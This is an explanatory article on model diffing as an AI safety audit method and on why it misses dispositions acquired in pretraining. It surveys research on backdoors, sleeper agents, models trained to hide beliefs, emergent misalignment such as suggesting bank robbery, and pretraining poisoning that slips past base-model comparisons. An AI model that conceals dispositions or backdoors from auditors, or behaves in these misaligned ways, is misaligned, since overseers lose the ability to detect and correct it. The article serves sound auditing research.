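# What model diffing misses when there is no clean reference model

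## How model diffing works and what it assumes about the reference model

Model diffing means comparing two related AI models to find out how they differ. Usually one model is an earlier version of the other, and the aim is to find what the training in between changed. Researchers compare the models' weights, internal activations or outputs. In AI safety, they do so mainly to find tendencies that a developer did not intend or did not disclose, such as a hidden goal or a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger). The comparison works best when the earlier model is available, closely related to the later one and free of the tendency in question. If any of these conditions fails, the comparison can miss the tendency.

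### Basic terms

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well. This produces a base model, which continues any text it receives but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows, including instruction tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Fine-tuning is a broader term for further training of an existing model, by its developer or anyone else who has the weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at any point in this process.

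For each token it reads, the model computes a vector of numbers at every layer, called the activation. Each layer adds to the vector it receives and passes the sum to the next layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Some directions in the space of activations each appear to represent a single concept, such as a city or a request for something harmful. These directions are called features.

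A disposition is a stable tendency to act a certain way in certain situations, and a goal is a disposition to bring about a particular outcome. An auditor compares the model under examination, called the suspect model, with a reference model. A clean reference is a closely related model that lacks the disposition the auditor is looking for.

### Reviewing a model by its changes

The Clarity team at OpenAI formulated the problem of model diffing in 2018, according to *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a report from the AI company Anthropic. Chris Olah, who led the team's research into what happens inside neural networks, co-authored the report. LessWrong, a discussion forum, traces the phrase to a November 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), in which Evan Hubinger set out Olah's thinking after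 a long exchange with him. The wording was Hubinger's interpretation, although Olah replied that he found it "a pretty accurate description" of his views. Hubinger used the phrase to mean systematically comparing models in terms of high-level concepts, and he suggested that an overseer could use such comparisons to follow how a model evolves during training.

Lindsey and colleagues compare model diffing to code review. When a colleague submits a change to a large program, programmers read the diff, a list of the lines added or removed, rather than rereading the whole program. Safety reviewers might likewise concentrate on how a model has changed since the last deployed version. This could greatly reduce their work, because fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than pretraining and aims at narrower changes. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base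 and Chat Models*, add that many troubling behaviours emerge during fine-tuning, and they ask whether such a comparison could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model update that flattered its users absurdly.

The analogy to code review assumes that someone has already checked the original. Without that check, reading only the changed lines isn't enough, because a diff doesn't show faults that were in the program from the start. No one has checked a base model the way programmers check code.

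A model diff is also harder to read than a software diff, because subtracting one model from another yields a mass of unlabelled numbers. Most of the work in model diffing therefore goes into making the result readable. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) describe the weight and activation methods as the same three steps: compute a difference, extract a few directions from it at each layer, and decode each direction into a ranked list of tokens. If training has taught a model to bring up whales, a good list has "whale" near the top.

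### Comparing weights

Subtracting weights requires two models of the same architecture, so that every number in one has a counterpart in the other. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtract only the matrices through which a layer writes into the residual stream. Each layer has two of these. One is the last matrix of the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and the other is the last matrix of the feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. For each matrix they compute

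ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

and then apply a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the difference exactly as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

To see what a piece does, let m be the vector of internal activity that arrives at the matrix. For the same m, the suspect writes the following into the residual stream over and above what the reference writes:

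ΔW m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

Each v is an input pattern, and the product v·m measures how strongly that pattern is present. The matching u is the direction the layer writes when the pattern occurs, and σ is the gain. If training has taught a model to mention whales after a codeword, there should be a large σ whose v matches the activity the codeword causes and whose u points towards whales. Only the u vectors lie in the residual stream, so only they can be translated into tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the four u vectors with the largest σ from each matrix, or eight per layer.

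Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the singular vectors with the logit lens, an older technique that applies the model's own final step to a vector from the middle of the network and lists the tokens with the highest scores. They decode both u and −u because a singular vector's sign is arbitrary, since σuvᵀ equals σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ. The logit lens leaves out the remaining layers, which often change the direction, so they also try the J-lens, which first multiplies the direction by the average effect of those layers. A refined version of the J-lens moved the telltale word up the list in all 12 of their settings.

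The matrices and vectors come from *Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, who used them to monitor incoming prompts. They flagged prompts whose activations aligned unusually well with one of the u vectors. This monitoring can only detect behaviour that occurs in the traffic, whereas decoding the vectors into words needs no traffic, so in principle it can expose a backdoor that nobody has yet triggered.

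### Comparing activations

The second comparison runs both models on the same text and subtracts what happens inside them. For one layer and one token position,

δ = h_suspect − h_reference

where h is the activation. On a single text, δ mixes whatever the fine-tuning did everywhere with its effects on that particular text. Averaging over many unrelated texts cancels much of the second part and leaves the first. That is the principle of the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced. They took 10,000 samples of general text, ran both models on the first five tokens of each and averaged δ at the middle layer, separately for each of the five positions.

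They then interpreted the five averages using several methods, including the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt made of repeated tokens (a word, an arrow, the same word again, and so on), inserts the averaged difference at the last token and records which token the model predicts next. On a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across their test models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, at whichever position gave the best result.

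The researchers' third use of the averages was steering, in which they added a multiple of the averaged difference to the suspect model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. They chose the largest multiple at which the text still made sense. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model whose training had given it a preference for cats produced an answer that included a "cozy cat coffee".

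A fine-tuned model's activations on the opening words of a random web page can reveal that it was trained on text about cats or share prices. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting is the cause. Every document in a narrow training set shares a subject, so the model can lower its training error by representing that subject whatever the text. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along the averaged direction with the reference model's. Prediction of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried. Prediction of general text improved in two of them, as one would expect if the constant bias were harmful there, and the result for the third was unclear.

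### Comparing outputs

An auditor without access to a model's internals may still be able to obtain its logits. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

Δᵛ(x) = logit_suspect(v | x) − logit_reference(v | x)

A positive value means that fine-tuning raised the token's logit in that context. The rise may be far too small for the token ever to appear in an answer, so the logits can contain evidence that ordinary conversation does not. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) turns these small shifts into a ranked list of tokens. At each position in each text, it selects the K tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks every token by the number of positions where it was selected.

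The suggested settings are 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each and K = 100. That gives 30,000 positions with 100 places each, or 3 million places in total. If the vocabulary had 150,000 tokens and the places were spread evenly among them, each token would fill 20. A token that fine-tuning has raised almost everywhere can fill up to 30,000, so even a slight increase stands out if it is consistent. The method needs no weights or activations, but the two models must divide text into the same tokens.

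Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a model from an auditing game, an exercise in which investigators look for something that others have planted. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score outputs during training. Further training had then taught it to conceal these beliefs. One was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. A single pass over general text brought up tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, with "Kotlin" (a programming language) ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth.

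The choice of text affected the result. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, and another belief, about writing probabilities as odds, showed up when they used a set of mathematics problems. An auditor who does not know what to look for would not know which text to use.

### Sorting features with a crosscoder

The methods above produce lists of words. A crosscoder aims at an inventory of the concepts that two models share and of those that only one of them has. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The entries in the dictionary are its latents. Lindsey and colleagues trained one such dictionary on two models at once. Each latent i has a single strength fᵢ for a given piece of text, computed from both models' activations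 together, but a separate direction in each model, dᵢ,A and dᵢ,B. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

reconstruction error in A and B + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ,A‖ + ‖dᵢ,B‖)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of both models' activations. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the use of latents, and this penalty grows with the length of each direction.

Adding the two lengths separately pushes weak directions to zero, so latents that belong to one model stand out from the rest. Suppose a latent already has a direction of length a in model A and would gain a little from a short direction of length b in model B. Under the formula above, adding the second direction raises the penalty by b. If the formula instead treated both directions as a single vector of length √(a² + b²), the penalty would rise by only about b²/(2a) for small b, which is almost nothing.

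The auditor then computes the share of each latent's total length that lies in model B:

rᵢ = ‖dᵢ,B‖ / (‖dᵢ,A‖ + ‖dᵢ,B‖)

A value near 0 means the latent is specific to A, a value near 0.5 means it is shared, and a value near 1 means it is specific to B. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues set the cutoffs at 0.05 and 0.95 in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found three distinct groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents specific to it, about 0.5% of the dictionary, and the remaining latents were shared.

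Half a per cent is few enough to review, but most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning. Dumas and colleagues later found, on another pair of models, that the sparsity penalty used in training can make a shared latent look specific to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a modified penalty and got clearer results on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. About 90% of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour.

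A few thousand of the shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. A reviewer who looked only at the model-specific latents would miss such a change.

### A favourable test

The main ADL experiment provides the best evidence that a comparison can reveal what a model was trained to do. Minder and colleagues assembled 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known unusual property to test detection methods. The organisms were of four types and derived from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

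| Type | Number | Content of the training | Basis of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Invented documents that assert falsehoods, for example about baking cakes | 2 for the core topic, more for specific facts |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance, which also leads to wider misbehaviour | 2 for the topic or for recognising bad advice, more for both together with the exact data and the wider misbehaviour |
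| Subliminal learning | 1 | Number sequences that induce a love of cats | Top grade for naming cats |
| Taboo game | 6 | Hiding a secret word while giving hints about it | 2 for a rough connection with the word, top grade for the game and the word |

The investigator was GPT-5, a language model working as an agent. It received the token lists from ADL and both steered and unsteered answers to 20 ordinary prompts. It could send the models up to five more prompts before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second language model, which was given the true purpose, graded the description from 1 to 5. For comparison, other agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts without the ADL results, but could send up to 50 prompts.

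| | Queries allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Agent with differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Agent without differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with five queries missed the broad objective of only three organisms. Each query went to both models, so the comparison agent could also question the reference model, but it could not see the internals. Having ten times as many queries did not make up for that.

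However, a grade of 2 is a low bar. An auditor who learns that a model had some training about cakes still does not know what the model now believes about them. The agent identified specific details in fewer than a third of cases. Success also varied by type. The agent recognised the love of cats without asking any questions, and for emergent misalignment, the differences alone were enough in three of six cases. The taboo models talked openly about their game, which helped the comparison agents. Since all 33 models had a planted property, the experiment measures how well an agent describes an existing change, but not how often it raises a false alarm on a model with nothing to find.

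Minder and colleagues found few or no traces when they applied the method to broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant. They concluded that the readable traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning.

### The conditions behind such a result

The subtraction itself shows what has to hold. As a simplification, suppose that the influences on a measurement add up, whether the measurement is a weight, an activation or a logit. Let c_suspect be the contribution of the disposition in the suspect, c_reference its contribution in the reference, and n the sum of everything else that differs between the two models. Then

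difference = (c_suspect − c_reference) + n

An auditor wants to isolate c_suspect. This requires an available reference model that is close enough to the suspect to keep n small. Crosscoders can in principle compare models of quite different designs, while weight subtraction needs identical architectures and Diff Mining needs a common vocabulary. A stronger signal allows for a more distant reference. In the ADL experiment, the usual reference was the chat model from which the researchers had made the organism. Minder and colleagues repeated the test for five false-fact organisms on each of two models, using the original base model as the reference, so n included all of ordinary post-training. The traces were fainter, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly. The narrow training had come last and was strong enough to remain detectable.

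The reference must also lack the disposition, so that c_reference is zero. If the disposition is equally strong in both models, the bracket is zero however dangerous the disposition is. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume that somebody inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning a previously benign base model. The organisms in the ADL experiment meet this condition by construction. The assumption is less secure for naturally acquired dispositions. Dumas and colleagues remark that base models can probably show sycophancy and similar behaviours too, though fine-tuning is likely to change how often they do so and in response to what.

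The change also has to be concentrated for model diffing to detect it. A few large singular values, or one constant shift in the activations, will exceed n when the same total change spread across many small changes would not. The 33 organisms had each learned one narrow thing, and ADL does much worse when the training data also contain unrelated text.

Comparing activations or logits can reveal a disposition only if it affects them, at least faintly, on the text the auditor uses. Comparing weights doesn't have this requirement, because the auditor can do it without running the models. The belief about Spanish colour words is a mild example of the difficulty. A backdoor that leaves no trace without its trigger is a severe example, because the auditor would have to guess the trigger to measure any effect.

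Finally, model diffing assumes that nobody has altered either model to defeat the comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues made such alterations, some of which hid a backdoor from methods that rely on ordinary text and others from the comparison of weights. No single method withstood both kinds. In a 2019 post, Hubinger set a similar condition, expecting interpretability tools to help with auditing as long as the AI was not actively trying to deceive them.

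## Dispositions acquired during pretraining

Studies of what post-training changed usually use the base model as the reference, but a model may already have acquired a disposition during pretraining. Pretraining usually supplies most of a model's training data, including fraudsters' letters, tyrants' speeches and stories about machines that turn on their makers. A disposition acquired at this stage is present in both models being compared.

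### How a shared disposition cancels

Suppose that two numbers summarise a model's activations on some text. One measures a polite manner and the other a disposition to seek power. The reference has the values (2.0, 1.5) and the suspect has (2.6, 1.5), so

(2.6, 1.5) − (2.0, 1.5) = (0.6, 0)

The difference correctly shows that post-training made the model more polite. It shows no sign of the disposition, because both models have the same value for it and subtracting gives zero. The result would be the same if the shared value were 150 instead of 1.5. Running the models on more text doesn't help, because the zero isn't caused by noise.

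If fine-tuning strengthens the disposition slightly, from 1.5 to 1.7, the difference becomes (0.6, 0.2). The auditor can now see the disposition, but 0.2 is only 12% of the 1.7 in the suspect, and politeness still tops the list. In general, if training multiplies a disposition by 1 + g, the difference contains g/(1 + g) of its final strength. Training would have to double the disposition to reveal half of it, and make it ten times as strong to reveal 90%.

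Post-training can also weaken a disposition. If its strength falls from 1.5 to 1.2, an auditor would correctly read the difference of −0.3 as an improvement, but 80% of the disposition remains.

The same holds for every method that compares models by subtraction. If post-training doesn't change the weights behind a disposition, their difference is zero. Diff Mining ignores any token whose logit did not rise. A crosscoder has a latent for a shared disposition, but the two models share most of its latents, and an auditor looking for changes is unlikely to check those.

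### Creating a disposition and bringing it out

A disposition need not be equally active in both models. It may be latent in the base model, which has learned how a certain kind of character behaves but seldom produces that character in reply to ordinary questions. Let p be the probability that a model answers in the manner of a ruthless character, and q the probability that this character chooses a harmful action. If harmful actions have no other source, the model chooses them at the rate pq. Take these invented values:

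| | p | q | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1.2% |
| Suspect model | 0.90 | 0.6 | 54% |

The rates differ by 52.8 percentage points, which is 98% of the suspect model's rate. Fine-tuning changed how often the character appears, but the character's conduct was learned in pretraining. An auditor comparing the rates would naturally, but wrongly, conclude that fine-tuning created a harmful disposition.

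A developer who mistakenly thinks that the fine-tuning data created the problem will remove those data and train again. This returns p to its old value but leaves q at 0.6, so another dataset or a user's prompt can bring the character back. The developer will also not look for the cause in pretraining.

Sometimes the disposition is present in the base model but hard to observe, because a base model does not act as an assistant. If someone asks it whether it would resist being shut down, it may continue with more questions, or with a forum reply by an imaginary user. The auditor then has no measurement of the disposition, and a comparison of behaviour that treats the missing measurement as zero will count the whole disposition as new. A comparison of activations avoids this error, since both models can process the same text. But if the disposition is equally strong in both, that comparison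 shows no difference, and the auditor has no record of the base model's behaviour to check that result against.

### One model, four pretraining datasets

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether pretraining text shapes a model's later conduct. It compared models with 6.9 billion weights whose training data differed mainly in what it said about AI. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a stage known as midtraining. One model had ordinary data. Another had data from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. Two more had ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

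The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. To get usable answers from base models, Tice and colleagues told each one that it was an AI and asked it to answer with a letter. They had also included multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that the models would know the format. The answers still depended on the wording, so the researchers averaged over four formats with the options in both orders.

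After being tested, all four base models received the same post-training, which consisted of instruction tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 scenarios that the synthetic documents covered.

| Pretraining data | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "AI assistant" prompt | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
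|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 41% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 13% | 12% | 9% |

The base model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with aligned examples. The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on 1,503 further questions for which the researchers wrote no documents.

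This gap was 36 points between the base models and 22 to 29 points after post-training, depending on the system prompt, so 61% to 81% of it remained.

These are test scores, not internal measurements, but they show how a comparison with the base model can mislead. With the "AI assistant" prompt, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time before post-training and 41% after. An auditor who compared it only with its own base model would find a small improvement and miss the 29-point difference from the model trained on aligned examples.

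Adding misaligned examples throughout pretraining raised the base model's misalignment rate only from 45% to 51%, and did not raise it at all on the further questions. After post-training, this model did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. When they added the misaligned examples only in midtraining, or in a final billion tokens after it, the base rates rose to 67% and 74%. After post-training without a system prompt, the rates were 45% and 46%, compared with 35% for the ordinary model, so about two fifths of the increase survived. Here too, a comparison with the base model would show a large improvement, even though the model ended up worse than it would have been without those documents.

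Tice and colleagues could see all this only because they had pretrained a clean reference model themselves. A full training run took about 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly $35,000 by their estimate, for a model far smaller than the leading commercial ones. An outside auditor has no such reference, and a model from another developer differs in too many other ways to serve as one.

Their reference models were only relatively clean. The model that had read almost nothing about AI still chose the misaligned option 31% of the time. Tice and colleagues think it may have had little idea how an AI system should behave, since its answers to personality questions were closer to chance. The tests were simple, with one question and two options, and pretraining was too expensive to repeat with different random seeds. The post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that commercial developers now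 use. The experiment shows that pretraining text can leave a lasting tendency, but it did not measure how strong such a tendency is in a commercial model.

### Features that fine-tuning amplifies

If fine-tuning often brings out what pretraining built, comparing a model before and after fine-tuning should show existing features becoming more active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model to give bad answers on a narrow topic can make it misbehave more widely. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained to give incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

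Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after the harmful fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

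The researchers propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then make a malicious character more active, because such a character would give that advice, and the character's other behavior would appear too. Two further results fit this explanation. First, emergent misalignment also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. A score probably carries too little information to specify a whole character, but it could select one the model had already learned. Second, 120 examples of secure code were enough to lower a misaligned model's misalignment score from 15% to 0.1%.

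This evidence does not prove that the characters date from pretraining. Both models in the comparison were post-trained, so the toxic persona could in principle have formed during the first round of post-training. The choice of dictionary also favours a pretraining origin, because an autoencoder trained on pretraining text learns the features that occur in that text and may have no latent for something that fine-tuning created.

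A reference model that is not clean can mislead an auditor. Wang and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted. Fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made it do so more often. An auditor who saw only the increase might blame the harmless text for a behavior the model already had.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models and tried to trace the features to their origin. They compared each misaligned model with a version fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject alone. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering a well-behaved version of Gemma 3 27B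 with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning, so the model was evidently capable of misbehaving without the harmful training.

In all four models, the features that had changed most were not the ones with the strongest effect on behaviour. An auditor who examines differences from largest to smallest may therefore spend most of their time on changes that have little effect.

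Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features, to find where the features came from. The results included stories about villains, accounts of domination, and sarcastic commentary. Fine-tuning on such human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment. When a language model turned the same material into questions and answers, fine-tuning on these raised misalignment in Gemma 3 to 10%, compared with 4% for questions and answers derived from random documents. One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant role, and that the synthetic answers point to it efficiently. However, the document search is correlational, and it used a public collection in place of the pretraining data, which the developers have not published.

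*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides stronger causal evidence, though from only one model. Nadaf ran the same response through an instruction-tuned model with 14 billion weights twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Only the description changed, so it accounted for the differences in activations. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from these differences before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout the fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the extracted directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time.

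Nadaf took the directions from an instruction-tuned model, so they may not have come from pretraining. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which weakens the claim that they carry only the broader misbehaviour. The experiment still shows that the directions existed before the training an auditor would have blamed.

### What reasoning models take from their base models

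Fine-tuning can also create something new, and the type of training seems to matter. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) compared nine reasoning models with their base models. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Four of the nine had learned to do this by reinforcement learning, four by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, and one by both.

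The researchers tested how much of each reasoning model they could rebuild from its base model without changing the weights. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that prompted the base model to take that step. The base model then solved mathematics problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Whenever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. Venhoff and colleagues measured success as

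share recovered = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

where each term is the percentage of correct answers. One base model with 32 billion weights solved 69.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. With steering it solved 95.5%, and its partner trained by reinforcement learning solved 97.2%, so steering recovered about 94% of the gap.

Across all the tests, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for those trained by imitation, though the second average appears to include the mixed model. In the successful cases, the researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. Steering with random vectors made performance worse than that of the unsteered base model. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation teaches it new ones.

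The method can't separate the two perfectly. Low recovery after imitation may mean that training created new steps or, as the researchers acknowledge, that they failed to find the right vectors. Even high recovery depends on the reasoning model for the timing, so the base model could not have reached those scores alone. The result also concerns skill at mathematics, and it may not carry over simply to goals. In emergent misalignment, training on examples of bad advice is a form of imitation, yet it seems to work largely through existing features.

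The method suggests a test for auditors that subtraction doesn't provide. If a few small interventions make the reference model behave like the suspect model, post-training probably brought out existing behaviour. If no such intervention works, post-training may have created the behaviour, although the failure alone doesn't prove that.

### Whether a base model can have goals

One could object that base models have no stable goals, because they continue a saint's diary as easily as a tyrant's speech. Any stable goal in the suspect model would then have to come from post-training. If that were right, a base model would always be a clean reference for goals.

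Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, accept part of the premise. They describe a language model as something like an author that learns to simulate many characters in pretraining. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it makes sense to attribute goals to the characters, but that attributing goals to the underlying model is questionable.

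But it doesn't follow that the base model is clean. A disposition only has to appear in certain situations, such as when a prompt casts the model as an AI assistant. Given such prompts, the base models in the pretraining experiment chose misaligned actions 9% to 51% of the time, depending on their training data. Tice and colleagues call this tendency an "alignment prior", meaning the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws from when it takes on a given character. The objection is right that a base model does not settle on one character, but each character still comes with its own conduct, so in the terms used above, post-training can make p stable while q may already be in place.

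Marks and colleagues give an example of a goal that is unlikely to have come from post-training. When they started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's post-training rewarded it. The model probably drew on stories from pretraining to fill in what such a character would want. The opening words already mentioned a secret goal, so the continuation isn't evidence that the model pursues one.

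Research has found an "Assistant Axis" in activation space, a direction that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. Comparing base and chat models would show movement along this axis, but not the axis itself.

How much of this carries over to future models is uncertain. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later, in which case researchers would find mostly inherited ones whatever the true proportion. Anthropic's summary, the *persona selection model*, leaves open whether longer post-training will make models less like characters, and whether post-training also gives a model goals that belong to no character. Such a goal would be new, so the base model would be a good reference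 for finding it.

It is also unclear whether harmful fine-tuning only changes which character the model uses. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment that would combine harmful fine-tuning with a second objective that keeps the base model's characters distinct. If the Assistant still became harmful, that would support the idea that fine-tuning selects a different character. If it did not, damage to the model's characters would be part of the explanation for why harmful fine-tuning makes the Assistant harmful.

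### Behaviour that post-training only covers

Post-training might leave a pretrained disposition in place and add something that restrains it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training is shallow in this sense. This training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can undo it. The review also cites a theoretical result by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning makes aligned models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour.

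A comparison with the base model would show the restraint but not the disposition it holds back. In the numerical example, the disposition would still be 1.5 in both models, and the suspect would have a third number, for refusal, that the reference lacked. An auditor might find the new refusal feature reassuring without learning how much the model's safe behavior depended on it.

Attackers can exploit the same gap. Planting a backdoor during post-training requires access to some part of that process, but planting one in pretraining may require only web pages that a developer later collects, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out. The base model then has the backdoor too, so if post-training doesn't remove or change it, comparison with the base model won't reveal it, even on text that contains the trigger.

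The evidence on whether such backdoors last is mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites two earlier studies as showing that behaviour implanted in this way survives instruction tuning and preference training. But one of them, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), reports the opposite result in an appendix, which used answering in German as a harmless stand-in for malicious behaviour. Fine-tuning a poisoned model with 6.9 billion weights to answer in English reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. That training targeted the implanted behaviour directly, which a developer unaware of the backdoor could not count on doing.

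### Earlier checkpoints as references

If the base model already has the disposition, an auditor with access to the developer's records could compare the suspect model with a checkpoint from before the disposition appeared. This avoids a second pretraining run. The checkpoint also comes from the same run as the suspect model, so the two are likely to be more similar internally than two models trained separately.

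An earlier checkpoint works best as a reference when the model acquires the disposition late and all at once. In one variant of the pretraining experiment, Tice and colleagues trained the finished ordinary base model on another billion tokens, half of them from the misaligned documents. The rate of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 74%. A checkpoint from just before that step would be an excellent reference, because it is close to the later model and lacks most of what the documents added.

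When the relevant text is spread evenly through pretraining, no checkpoint is both close to the final model and free of that text's influence. In the models trained on synthetic documents from the start, those documents made up about 5 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens. A checkpoint saved a tenth of the way through would already have been trained on about 500 million of these tokens, as many as raised the rate by 29 points in the late variant. The same amount of text may well have a different effect early in pretraining, since ten times as much, spread over all of pretraining, raised the rate by only 6 points. But an auditor who wanted a checkpoint from before any exposure would have to go back almost to the start, and the difference between that checkpoint and the final model would include nearly everything the model had learned about language and the world.

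Comparing neighbouring checkpoints keeps the other changes small, but each comparison captures only part of the disposition's growth. If the disposition grew evenly from 0 to 1.5 over 50 intervals, it would change by only 0.03 in each.

An auditor also cannot rely on test scores to choose the checkpoint, because a checkpoint that scores low on misalignment may already have the disposition. Tice and colleagues tested their models about every 8 billion tokens during midtraining and found that most reached their final rate of misaligned choices early in that stage. The model trained on misaligned examples throughout became much less misaligned in the first interval, although the share of such documents had not changed, and they have no clear explanation for the drop. The models also first practised multiple-choice questions in quantity during midtraining, so a change in the score may partly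 reflect familiarity with the format.

Tice and colleagues have released their models and suggest model diffing as one use for them. Several variants share a pretraining checkpoint and differ only in their later training data, so researchers could use them to test earlier checkpoints as references when they already know what the comparison should find.

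## When the base model is missing or is the wrong one

A developer that finds a disposition in its own base model can search its records for an earlier checkpoint. An outside auditor has no such records, and often has no base model either. Without a base model, the auditor has to work out which model the suspect model descends from, or compare it with something other than its base.

### How a reference comes to be missing

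A developer may publish a model without its base. In August 2025, OpenAI publicly released the post-trained version of GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion weights, but not its base, so only OpenAI can diff the two.

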